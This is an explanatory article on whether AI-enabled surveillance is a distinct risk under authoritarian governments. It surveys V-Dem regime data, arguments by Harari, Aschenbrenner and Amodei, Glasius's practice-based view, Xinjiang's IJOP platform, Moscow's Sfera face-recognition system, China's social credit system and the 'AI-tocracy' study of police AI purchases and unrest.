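# AI-Enabled Authoritarian Surveillance as a Distinct Risk: The Comparison with AI Development in Liberal Democracies

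## What does the comparison claim, and who makes it?

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to identify, track, read or rate people from images, messages and records. Examples include camera networks that match passing faces against a police list and programs that score welfare claimants for likely fraud. Governments of very different kinds run such systems, but many writers on AI risk hold that AI is more dangerous under an authoritarian government than under a liberal democracy. Some mean only surveillance, while others mean AI development as a whole, including the values that models pick up in training and how a government reacts when a model does damage. The comparison matters for policy because it is one of the main arguments for keeping advanced computer chips out of China.

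A liberal democracy is a government chosen by voters in competitive elections and limited by courts, a legislature, a free press and individual rights. An authoritarian government cannot be removed by voters in fair elections and is only weakly constrained by courts, the press and the opposition. The term covers one-party states such as China and states such as Russia that hold elections but deny the opposition a fair chance. An authoritarian practice is an act by either kind of government that silences people or escapes accountability, so a democracy can commit one and still be a democracy.

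### Regimes on a scale

Few political scientists would sort the world's governments into just two types. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, Sweden, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to score countries on hundreds of attributes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts governments into four types based on those scores.

| Type | What marks it | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
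|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Netherlands, Germany, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom and fairness around them | 57 | 46% | Russia, India, Hungary |
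| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, North Korea |

Thirteen of the democracies are close enough to the dividing line that they might be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere between 74 and 95. Countries also change categories, and in 2025 the United States dropped out of the top one for the first time in over 50 years. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell 24 percent in one year, taking it from 20th to 51st place out of 179. These scores are expert judgments, and other experts might score the year differently. Nord and colleagues mark the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel as cases that could still belong one category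 higher, and they find American elections stable so far.

Most people who compare "China" with "the democracies" would count all three of those countries as democracies, which is defensible under the looser definition above. But the democratic side of the comparison then changes over time, so the comparison makes more sense as a claim about how strong the checks on a government are at a given time than as one about two fixed groups of countries.

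### Five claims

People who make the comparison usually treat several claims as one. Five of them are worth naming separately, because each can be true or false independently of the others.

1. The surveillance claim: AI surveillance helps rulers who face few checks more than it helps elected ones. Both get a list of suspects from the same software, but a judge or a newspaper may stop the elected government from acting on it.
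2. The export claim: authoritarian governments and their companies sell the equipment abroad, and authoritarian practices travel with it.
3. The values claim: AI built under such rulers carries their values, for instance because developers train a chatbot to repeat the official account of history.
4. The accident claim: such governments handle AI accidents worse, because officials hide bad news and nobody outside can force it into the open.
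5. The permanence claim: AI could make their rule permanent. The usual term is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse.

The values claim is easily confused with misalignment, a more familiar worry in AI safety, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. A chatbot that censors exactly as its developers wished is aligned in this sense, but its values are misspecified. The developers gave it goals or rules that differ from what the people it affects want or would benefit from. Better technical control over AI reduces misalignment but not value misspecification, and it may make things worse by helping censors build chatbots that follow their instructions more reliably.

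Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Surveillance could help autocrats at home and change nothing abroad, if the foreign buyers were already spying on their citizens with older tools. A government could instil its values in every model it builds and also be very careful about accidents, because it fears for its own position. Permanent rule could arise in a democracy whose leader seized power with AI, and the permanence claim would then be right about the danger but wrong about its source. Each claim also needs its own evidence. Proof that Chinese police use face recognition on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the region of Xinjiang, is no evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would treat a model that misbehaves, and little evidence about Saudi Arabia.

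### How the comparison developed

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) made an influential early version of the surveillance claim in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, which treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, this concentration was a handicap because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. He argued that machine learning may reverse the advantage because it works better with more data, so a state that ignores privacy and puts a billion people's records into one database will end up with better algorithms than a state that holds partial records on a million. He expected the gain to extend well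 beyond policing, for example to genetics and medical research.

That is an argument about efficiency. Harari offers no measurements and relies on one general property of machine learning and one historical contrast. He also sees the danger outside dictatorships. His hypothetical future victim is a North Korean whose biometric bracelet registers anger at a picture of the leader, but his present-day example is the West Bank, where he says Israeli forces use algorithms to help monitor Palestinians' calls, posts and movements. In October 2017 they arrested a labourer who had posted "Good morning!" on Facebook beside a photo of a bulldozer, because translation software had rendered the greeting as a threat. They released him once they realised the mistake.

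Six years later the comparison had become an argument about a race between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024, and its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He predicted that whoever leads in it will hold a decisive military advantage, and that a dictator could use it to assess every citizen for dissent and make his rule permanent. He also touched on the values and accident claims, writing that the Chinese Communist Party could enforce its own conception of truth completely and that China might overtake the United States by being less cautious. But he allowed that the Party might instead decide that AI threatens it and impose stifling regulation.

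Aschenbrenner writes that he supports freedom and democracy because "I don't know what the right values are". His argument does not depend on Western values being superior. Since nobody knows the right values, he wants a system that can notice and correct its errors. That reason applies to a democracy only while its institutions work, which he partly concedes when he writes that anyone who holds such power will find it hard to resist using it.

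The fullest recent statement is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He worries about four uses of it that tend to favour autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. On surveillance he goes further than Harari, suggesting that such a system might read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

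### Whom Amodei ranks as threats

Amodei then asks who might misuse these tools. He looks for access to AI, existing political power, and a history of repression, any one of which is enough to concern him. He ranks four groups by severity.

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state that it has used against the Uyghurs. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome both in China and in other autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

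Amodei next discusses democracies that are competitive in AI. He wants them to have strong AI tools to defend against autocracies, but warns that they could turn those tools on their own citizens. In the United States, the usual protections include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the army for policing. Amodei worries that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a government could get around both the laws and the norms behind them. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could. He also notes that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

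He considers non-democratic countries with large datacentres, other than China, a lesser risk than these. They have no companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but their governments could seize the datacentres and run such models for themselves. He concedes that there are arguments for building datacentres in some of these countries if companies from democracies keep control.

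Amodei ranks AI companies last. They control datacentres, train the models and understand them best, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei admits that it is awkward for someone in his job to raise this. He also has an interest in the top of the list, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. That does not make his ranking wrong, but it is relevant because he uses the ranking to argue for limits on chip sales to China.

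Capability counts for at least as much in Amodei's list as the type of regime. He puts democracies second because they have the technology, and China first because it combines the technology with autocratic government. If the essay were simply a warning about authoritarian governments, every autocracy with a datacentre would rank above every democracy. We learn rather little from the list about the 34 other closed autocracies in V-Dem's count, and Amodei himself says that most less democratic countries are not leading players in AI.

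### What "distinct" can mean

Calling authoritarian AI surveillance a distinct risk can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The risk might differ in kind, meaning that AI would make something possible under authoritarian rule that has no counterpart in a democracy. One good counterexample would refute this claim. Amodei's main argument is that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas machines would not. He applies nearly the same reasoning to democracies, so this mechanism cannot distinguish the two.

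Authoritarian AI surveillance might differ in degree from surveillance in liberal democracies. On this version of the claim, both kinds of government use the same tools in similar ways, but authoritarian ones use them on more people, with worse consequences. Counterexamples don't refute this version. Testing it requires measurements that compare otherwise similar countries, since China differs from the Netherlands in size, wealth and policing as well as in its form of government.

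Or the damage might be harder to correct under authoritarian rule. A democracy may build the same abusive system, but a court can strike it down, a reporter can expose it, and voters can remove the people responsible. This reading is closest to Aschenbrenner's point about error, and it looks like the strongest of the three because it can be true even though democracies also misbehave. But it needs proof that the correction happens. The labourer in Harari's story went free, but he could not vote to change the system he lived under, because Palestinians in the West Bank have no vote for the Israeli parliament. V-Dem rates Israel an electoral democracy and rates the West Bank separately, as an electoral autocracy, so a country's rating can leave out people over whom its government has power.

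### The rival view: look at practices

Marlies Glasius, a professor of international relations at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the labels are the problem. In *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018), she objects that political scientists define authoritarianism only as a lack of democracy, pay too much attention to elections, and assume authoritarianism exists only at the state level. In a shorter version, *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders*, she proposes looking for patterns of action that sabotage accountability to the people under someone's control, by keeping information from them or disabling their voice. Repeated disinformation from several officials on one subject counts as such a pattern, but a single lie does not.

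Her example is the bulk data collection of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. At a congressional hearing earlier that year, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was asked whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He answered, "No, sir, not wittingly." Glasius considers the spying itself perhaps more illiberal than authoritarian, but the secrecy and disinformation around it authoritarian. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere Prologue* (2018) makes the same distinction: illiberal practices infringe on a person's autonomy and dignity, while authoritarian practices sabotage accountability and so threaten democracy. Hintz and Milan, in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, go further and treat data-based surveillance itself as a Western authoritarian practice, which grows out of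 cooperation between states and industry.

Barez, Friend and colleagues apply this approach to machine learning in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025). They decline to define authoritarianism or to call any country authoritarian. They use "AI-enabled authoritarianism" to mean government uses of machine learning that violate liberal norms, in particular the rights to privacy and free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argue that the danger arises because the technology takes in huge amounts of data, makes predictions, acts without a human decision, and reasons in ways outsiders cannot inspect. Their examples include China's camera networks, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud, and live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police.

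Under that definition, any violation of liberal norms counts as AI-enabled authoritarianism, so a single violation is enough to find it in a democracy, and nearly every democracy will have at least one. Barez and colleagues say openly that they argue by example. Examples seriously weaken the idea that the risk differs in kind, but they cannot show that it is equally large everywhere, and Glasius herself writes that authoritarian practices are rife in authoritarian regimes.

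A related version of the rival view puts the danger in concentrated power. Harari feared a small elite that might sit in San Francisco as well as in Beijing, and Amodei himself fears having too few "fingers on the button." People on both sides can accept much of this, but they disagree about whether the type of regime still matters once you know the practice. Suppose a Dutch ministry and a Chinese one run the same scoring program in secret. Glasius could call both of them authoritarian practices. A defender of the comparison can agree, and ask what happens in the year after a journalist finds out. Barez and colleagues would reply that this defense depends on discovery, and the harm tends to stay invisible until a whistleblower or a lawsuit exposes it.

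## What does AI add to state surveillance?

A government that watches its population has to collect information, identify the people it concerns, combine it into records, rate people by how suspicious they look, and act on the result. In the two authoritarian systems that outsiders know best, in Xinjiang and Moscow, machine learning does a lot of the work at one or two of these steps, and people do most of the rest. Vendors and critics both tend to talk as if AI speeds up all five.

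### The five steps

Collecting surveillance data depends more on cheap hardware than on AI. Cameras, phones and checkpoints produce records whether or not an algorithm ever processes them. Machine learning makes those records more useful because software can now turn a phone call into text or a street scene into a list of number plates. This gives police a reason to keep material that nobody would have had time to go through. But sensors miss a lot of information. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a study of a police app in Xinjiang, describes officials who visited homes to ask whether the family owned exercise equipment and how it kept in touch with relatives abroad.

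AI has changed identification more than any other part of surveillance. A face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on many photographs until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. At a station gate, the program compares each passing face with those on a watch list and reports a match when two lists of numbers are close enough. It can check a passer-by against thousands of photographs in a few seconds, which no officer could do. People still have to choose the faces on the watch list and stop the person identified.

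Joining records is mostly ordinary database work. Once phone contracts and car registrations all carry the same national identity number, a program can link them without machine learning. Machine learning helps with records that carry no number, such as a face or a voice. The usual obstacle to joining records is bureaucratic. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who has interviewed security personnel around the world, says that security forces often fail to share data with each other. Xinjiang's authorities have gone further than most in overcoming this. Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes an official notice under which second-hand car markets check the identity cards of buyers and sellers and upload the details to the traffic police, whose records connect to the region's main policing platform.

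Rating people is harder. Officials can write the rules themselves or have a program learn from past cases which people tend to turn out dangerous. The second method can flag mostly harmless people when the base rate, the share of the population that is actually dangerous, is very low. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a program that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all of the ten but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That produces about 10,000 false positives, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat.

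Anastasopoulos and Lian slightly overstate the point when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A program that wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms in their example, and half of its flags would be correct. But developers would need many confirmed cases to train a program that accurate, and dissidents are rare and change their habits once they learn what the police are looking for. For this reason, Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish confirming the identity of someone already on file, which AI does well, from picking risky strangers out of a population, which it does badly.

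Acting is the step that uses the least machine learning. Officers knock on doors, question people and drive them to police stations. Software can impose some smaller penalties alone, such as by keeping a gate shut. In Xinjiang, the policing platform sends real-time warnings to checkpoints, which Human Rights Watch compares to a series of invisible fences. Some residents can move around fairly freely, while others cannot leave their registered area or enter public places.

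### The labour argument

The main reason to think that AI helps rulers who face few checks is that it saves labour. The usual comparison is with East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. Historians working from its files count about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million people. That is roughly one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants, and much of what they gathered was on paper, which someone else then had to read.

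A force like that is expensive, and its members get tired, warn their friends and sometimes refuse orders. Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT, told Olvera that AI surveillance lets cash-strapped autocracies deter people as a police patrol would, without having to pay for or manage one. He says such governments may even come to look less violent if the technology scares people off before unrest starts. The same reasoning extends to soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot, which raises the question of whether a regime could last forever.

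There are two reasons for caution about the everyday version. Olvera points out that the Stasi kept dissent from taking root for decades without AI, so a government willing to pay for the labour can run a police state anyway. China still pays for that labour, despite having some of the most advanced surveillance technology in the world. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, list the neighbourhood committees, local cadres, community police stations and surveillance operatives on which the Communist Party still relies. They think AI adds speed, scale and the ability to adapt, and makes the biggest difference to governments that never had such a network of people.

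### What it costs to read everything

Reading is the job in an old-fashioned police state that language models take over most directly. Companies that run these models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The cost of reading a whole population's communications is therefore

people × tokens per person per day × price per token.

With AI, a large state could afford to read all of its citizens' calls and messages. If each of China's 1.4 billion people produced 20,000 tokens a day in calls and messages, or about 15,000 words, the total would be 28 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them would cost $2.8 million a day, or about $1 billion a year, which is 73 cents per person. OpenAI charged that price for input text to GPT-4.1 nano, its cheapest model when it came out in April 2025. Prices change quickly and better models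 cost more, but even at $1 per million tokens the reading would cost about $10 billion a year, which a large state could still afford. A government could not do this with human readers, because at 250 words a minute each citizen's daily text would take an hour to read, and the whole job would require 175 million people reading full time.

This sum covers only the reading. Someone also has to collect the calls and messages, many of which are encrypted, transcribe the speech, store all of it, and check the alerts. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of people each day, it would raise 14 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 290,000 people working full time, slightly more than the Stasi's staff and informers combined.

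With a stricter threshold that cut false alarms by 99%, the police would need only about 2,900 checkers, but they would also miss more of the people they wanted to find. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a choice between speed and error. If the police let the software act alone, its mistakes lead to wrongful detentions nationwide, but if officers verify every alert, the alerts pile up and automation helps less. The police could have a second model check the first model's alerts, but that helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

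### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the main police data system in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has carried out mass detentions since late 2016. Human Rights Watch cites estimates of up to a million people in camps, out of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplies the system. In 2016 the parent company announced a program to predict terrorism by collating information about citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity.

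Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it to find out what tasks it gave officers. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central servers. They read the app's source code and reconstructed many of its menus and forms, but they saw none of the data behind it, and they call the central system largely a black box.

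Officers use the app to enter personal details, report things they find suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions". A mission begins when the central system sends an officer the name of someone who has, for example, left their registered area without permission or used more electricity than normal. The officer interviews the person or their relatives and fills in a form covering bank accounts, family members, and any use of 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Police detain some of these people and send them to the camps.

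Much of the platform appears to run on plain if-then rules. Under one rule, officers should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. A programmer can write that rule in one line, without training a model. Human Rights Watch concludes that the system may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise, and adds that outsiders don't know how far the central system uses big-data algorithms.

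*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) states flatly that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determine detentions. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), however, quotes James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, who calls the platform a machine-learning system that substitutes AI for human judgment. The evidence supports the more hedged account from Human Rights Watch, which examined the software itself. If that account is right, the most famous case of AI repression may use very little AI to pick people out, though some of the cameras that feed the system use face recognition.

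Crude rules can do enormous harm. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, with brief reasons why the platform had flagged each one. It flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. The platform flagged others for reasons such as studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, or being born after the 1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the people on the list, but did not allege that any of them had committed or planned violence. About four in five of that group were listed because of what a relative had done.

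The platform also worked quickly. ICIJ obtained secret police bulletins from June 2017, and according to one, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in a single week. Security officials sent 15,683 of those people to camps and formally arrested 706. They put most of the others under preventive surveillance (2,096) or listed them as people they were temporarily unable to detain (5,508), according to the Irish Times' *China Cables*. So officials detained, or apparently meant to detain, about 90 percent of the people the platform named. The Chinese government calls the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and says that the camps were vocational training centres. Experts whom ICIJ consulted judged the documents authentic.

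Another of these bulletins illustrates the base-rate problem. It counts 1,869,100 Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app that the authorities distrusted, and reports that 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. By the government's own figures, a rule that treats Zapya use as suspicious flags more than 58,000 people for every one it is supposedly meant to catch. So many false positives would badly hamper a police force trying to find terrorists, but they matter much less to a government that wants to control a whole population. Human Rights Watch argues that fighting terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

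The 90 percent figure may not mean that police simply obeyed the software. A local official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that each area had an arrest quota, which officials met by detaining drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Officials with quotas to fill can use a system that produces names even if the names are poor leads. Later the same officials had more verification tasks than they could finish, so they cut corners. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they filled in the form and left.

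Surveillance in Xinjiang took many people. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres from government offices and state companies to visit and watch residents. That is about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police. This is close to the Stasi's ratio, though the comparison is rough because the cadres had other duties on these visits. The Xinjiang system gave the watchers more to do and made them easier to manage, rather than replacing them. Human Rights Watch found that the app logs officers' locations when they submit information and scores them on how well they complete their tasks. A ruler who worries about reluctant officials can get some of the benefit of replacing them by seeing who is slacking.

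### Moscow's Sfera

In Moscow, machine learning identifies people on camera, and humans decide whom to look for. The city began connecting its street cameras to face recognition in 2017, starting with about 3,000. By September 2020 it had equipped all of its roughly 175,000 cameras, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000. The metro's face recognition system, Sfera ("sphere"), photographs passengers as they go through the gates and compares the photos with a database. If it finds a match, police arrive within seconds or minutes, according to 29 people who were stopped this way and interviewed for Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*.

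One of the 29 was Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who stood alone in a Moscow square in May 2022 with a home-made anti-war poster. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the cameras had flagged him because of his activism. They released him after a few hours and detained him again on his way home. An officer from the state's anti-extremism centre then advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child. Police detained him in the metro again in June, August and September.

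At first the police used cameras mainly to find people after a protest. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reports that about 90 percent of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed. Only a few of the case files directly mention a face-recognition algorithm. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, officials used ordinary footage from the city's cameras, so these numbers measure camera surveillance better than AI.

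After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the police also began to use face recognition to detain people before they could protest. The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info counted at least 141 of these preventive detentions that year, typically on public holidays or when anti-war feeling ran high. The people who spoke to Reuters had spent between ten minutes and 18 hours in custody. At least 12 had signed a promise not to protest or acknowledged a warning, and none of them faced charges. By August 2023, OVD-Info (2023) knew of at least 595 cases, including the 141 detentions, in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. Both counts are minimums, because the group depends largely on people coming forward.

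The police found other uses for the system too. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports by BBC Russian and several Telegram channels that the system had led officers to at least seven men avoiding the draft. A journalist named Pyotr Ivanov told the International Press Institute (IPI) that police stopped him as he entered the metro in Moscow and did not know why they were detaining him, only that Sfera had flagged him. By his account, the officer who stopped him did not need to know who had put his face on a list or why.

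On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard cutout of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him within days, and arrested him in the metro on 30 August. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities in advance that he would demonstrate with a "quickly (de)assembled object". The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) also records that the fine took a lot of manual work. Officers watched station recordings, took screenshots and printed them out. At one station they requested 20 minutes of video from each of 22 cameras, more than seven hours in total.

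Police allegedly told Glukhin that they had identified him using face recognition, but the government did not confirm this. Biometric Update reports that the judges inferred its use because they could find no other explanation for how quickly he was identified. They held that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* describes the judgment as unanimous and as the first on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights.

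The court called face recognition highly intrusive and said that its use against peaceful protesters could frighten people out of demonstrating. It did not ban the technology, but asked for detailed rules and strong safeguards, with even stronger ones for live recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the ruling as finding face recognition intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The ruling could do little for people in Moscow, because Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and was no longer party to the European human rights convention by that September. The judgment now matters mostly as a precedent for the countries that remain in the convention.

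### Language models in use and on paper

Neither Sfera nor the Xinjiang app relied on language models. There is less evidence about how police and censors use these models, and much of it consists of plans. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users, apparently based in China, were debugging code for a tool to monitor social media posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, which OpenAI could not confirm. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. If so, neither OpenAI nor Meta could shut the tool down.

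In October 2025 OpenAI banned more accounts that it linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities of their movements. The request is evidence that someone wanted such a system or hoped to sell one, but not that anyone built it. OpenAI can observe only the people who use its products, so a Chinese police force that runs a domestic model would not appear in its reports.

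The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, reported in December 2025 that Chinese institutions were developing language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean that could help officials monitor what people say in those languages. Censors have always needed staff who can read the language they monitor, and the models would remove that obstacle if they work. But they were still in development, and a long way from leading to arrests.

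Procurement notices are stronger evidence than proposals because a government has at least committed money, but they don't show how the system is used. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 notice for an IJOP system priced at 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million) in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. How the police use that system is unclear. Code in a working app can also be misleading evidence of a company's involvement. The Xinjiang app contained face-recognition code from the Chinese company Face++ for logging officers in, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not function, and Face++ said that it had no relationship with the platform.

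Officials and companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Feldstein told Olvera that public security agencies often overstate how powerful their systems are, and people who believe they are under constant watch may censor themselves even if no one is watching. China's own rules suggest that the government does not fully trust automated censorship. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that since March 2022 platforms whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file details of them in a national registry, and that later rules on generative AI call for human review of politically sensitive functions.

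### The social credit system

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments. Many people believe that it gives every citizen a score, which AI calculates from their behaviour and which decides what they may do, but no such national score exists. The best-known part of the system is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who have failed to obey court judgments, often by not paying a debt. People on that list may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried out points schemes for residents, but most of these have little effect on anyone's life. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confuse with the government's system, is a private product of the payments company Ant.

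Sania and colleagues repeat the error when they give the social credit system as an example of AI mass surveillance that scores behaviour, as do Carrozza and colleagues when they write that it tracks behaviour across domains. A court blacklist needs a database and an identity number, but no machine learning. The blacklist also seems largely separate from the policing platform in Xinjiang. When Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 identity numbers from the Aksu detainees against it, only two matched.

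China's pandemic Health Code came much closer to the popular image. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status on their phone, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. The rating triggered the penalty directly, without an officer deciding each case. In 2022 depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest because they could not withdraw their money from rural banks. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red.

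## Does AI surveillance keep authoritarian governments in power?

The case of the depositors whose health codes turned red doesn't show that AI surveillance keeps governments in power. Nobody has yet measured whether AI makes governments last longer, because police forces have used face recognition on a large scale for only about a decade. Economists and political scientists have studied protests, arrests and budgets instead. Nearly all of their data come from China, whose police have more money and better technology than most, so the results may not hold for other autocracies.

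### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports worldwide. They matched these with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with face-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government between a county and a province, quarter by quarter.

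Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 episodes, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 of a standard deviation. That is roughly 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded afterwards, so the police seem to have been reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. These police hiring figures are some of the better evidence that AI saves police labour, although they leave out the cadres and neighbourhood committees who do much of the surveillance.

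It is much harder to find out whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy AI where unrest is high, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so a simple comparison could make the software look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is and which the police cannot influence. They fed 18 daily weather measurements into a statistical procedure that selects the combinations best at predicting unrest.

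Stanford's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, an SCCEI summary of an earlier version of the study, gives good weather as an example of what helps protests. But the study's top predictors involve thunder, rain and air pressure, mostly in combination with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather alone predicts unrest poorly. The method therefore relies on days when there is already unrest somewhere in the country, and local weather helps determine whether it also occurs in a particular place.

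Predicting unrest from the weather also provided a second check that unrest leads to purchases. Using only the predicted unrest gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation. But this method splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, so the simple estimate of 0.20 is probably the better guide.

The main result is that the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 of a standard deviation. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. When police had bought cameras along with the AI, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that the software matters.

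Well-run local governments may buy more AI and also give people less to protest about, which could explain the result. To test this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation with AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks. This placebo test should show no effect if police use of AI is what matters, and it showed a cut of only about a twentieth, which could easily be chance. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' prospects of promotion did not explain the result either. But a police chief worried enough to buy software may also recruit informers or pay off people with grievances, and the estimated effect of AI could include the effect of those efforts. A contract also doesn't prove that anyone used the system.

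The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the four reported versions, and the simplest version is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Part of the gap between the police and placebo results could therefore be due to chance too.

The weather method measures how strongly unrest in a place responds to the weather, not how much unrest the place has. In the version with cameras, more equipment is associated with more unrest when the weather is average, probably because police buy it when trouble is growing. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results suggest the technology "is effective in chilling unrest", but the article notes that he and his co-authors could not estimate the effect directly.

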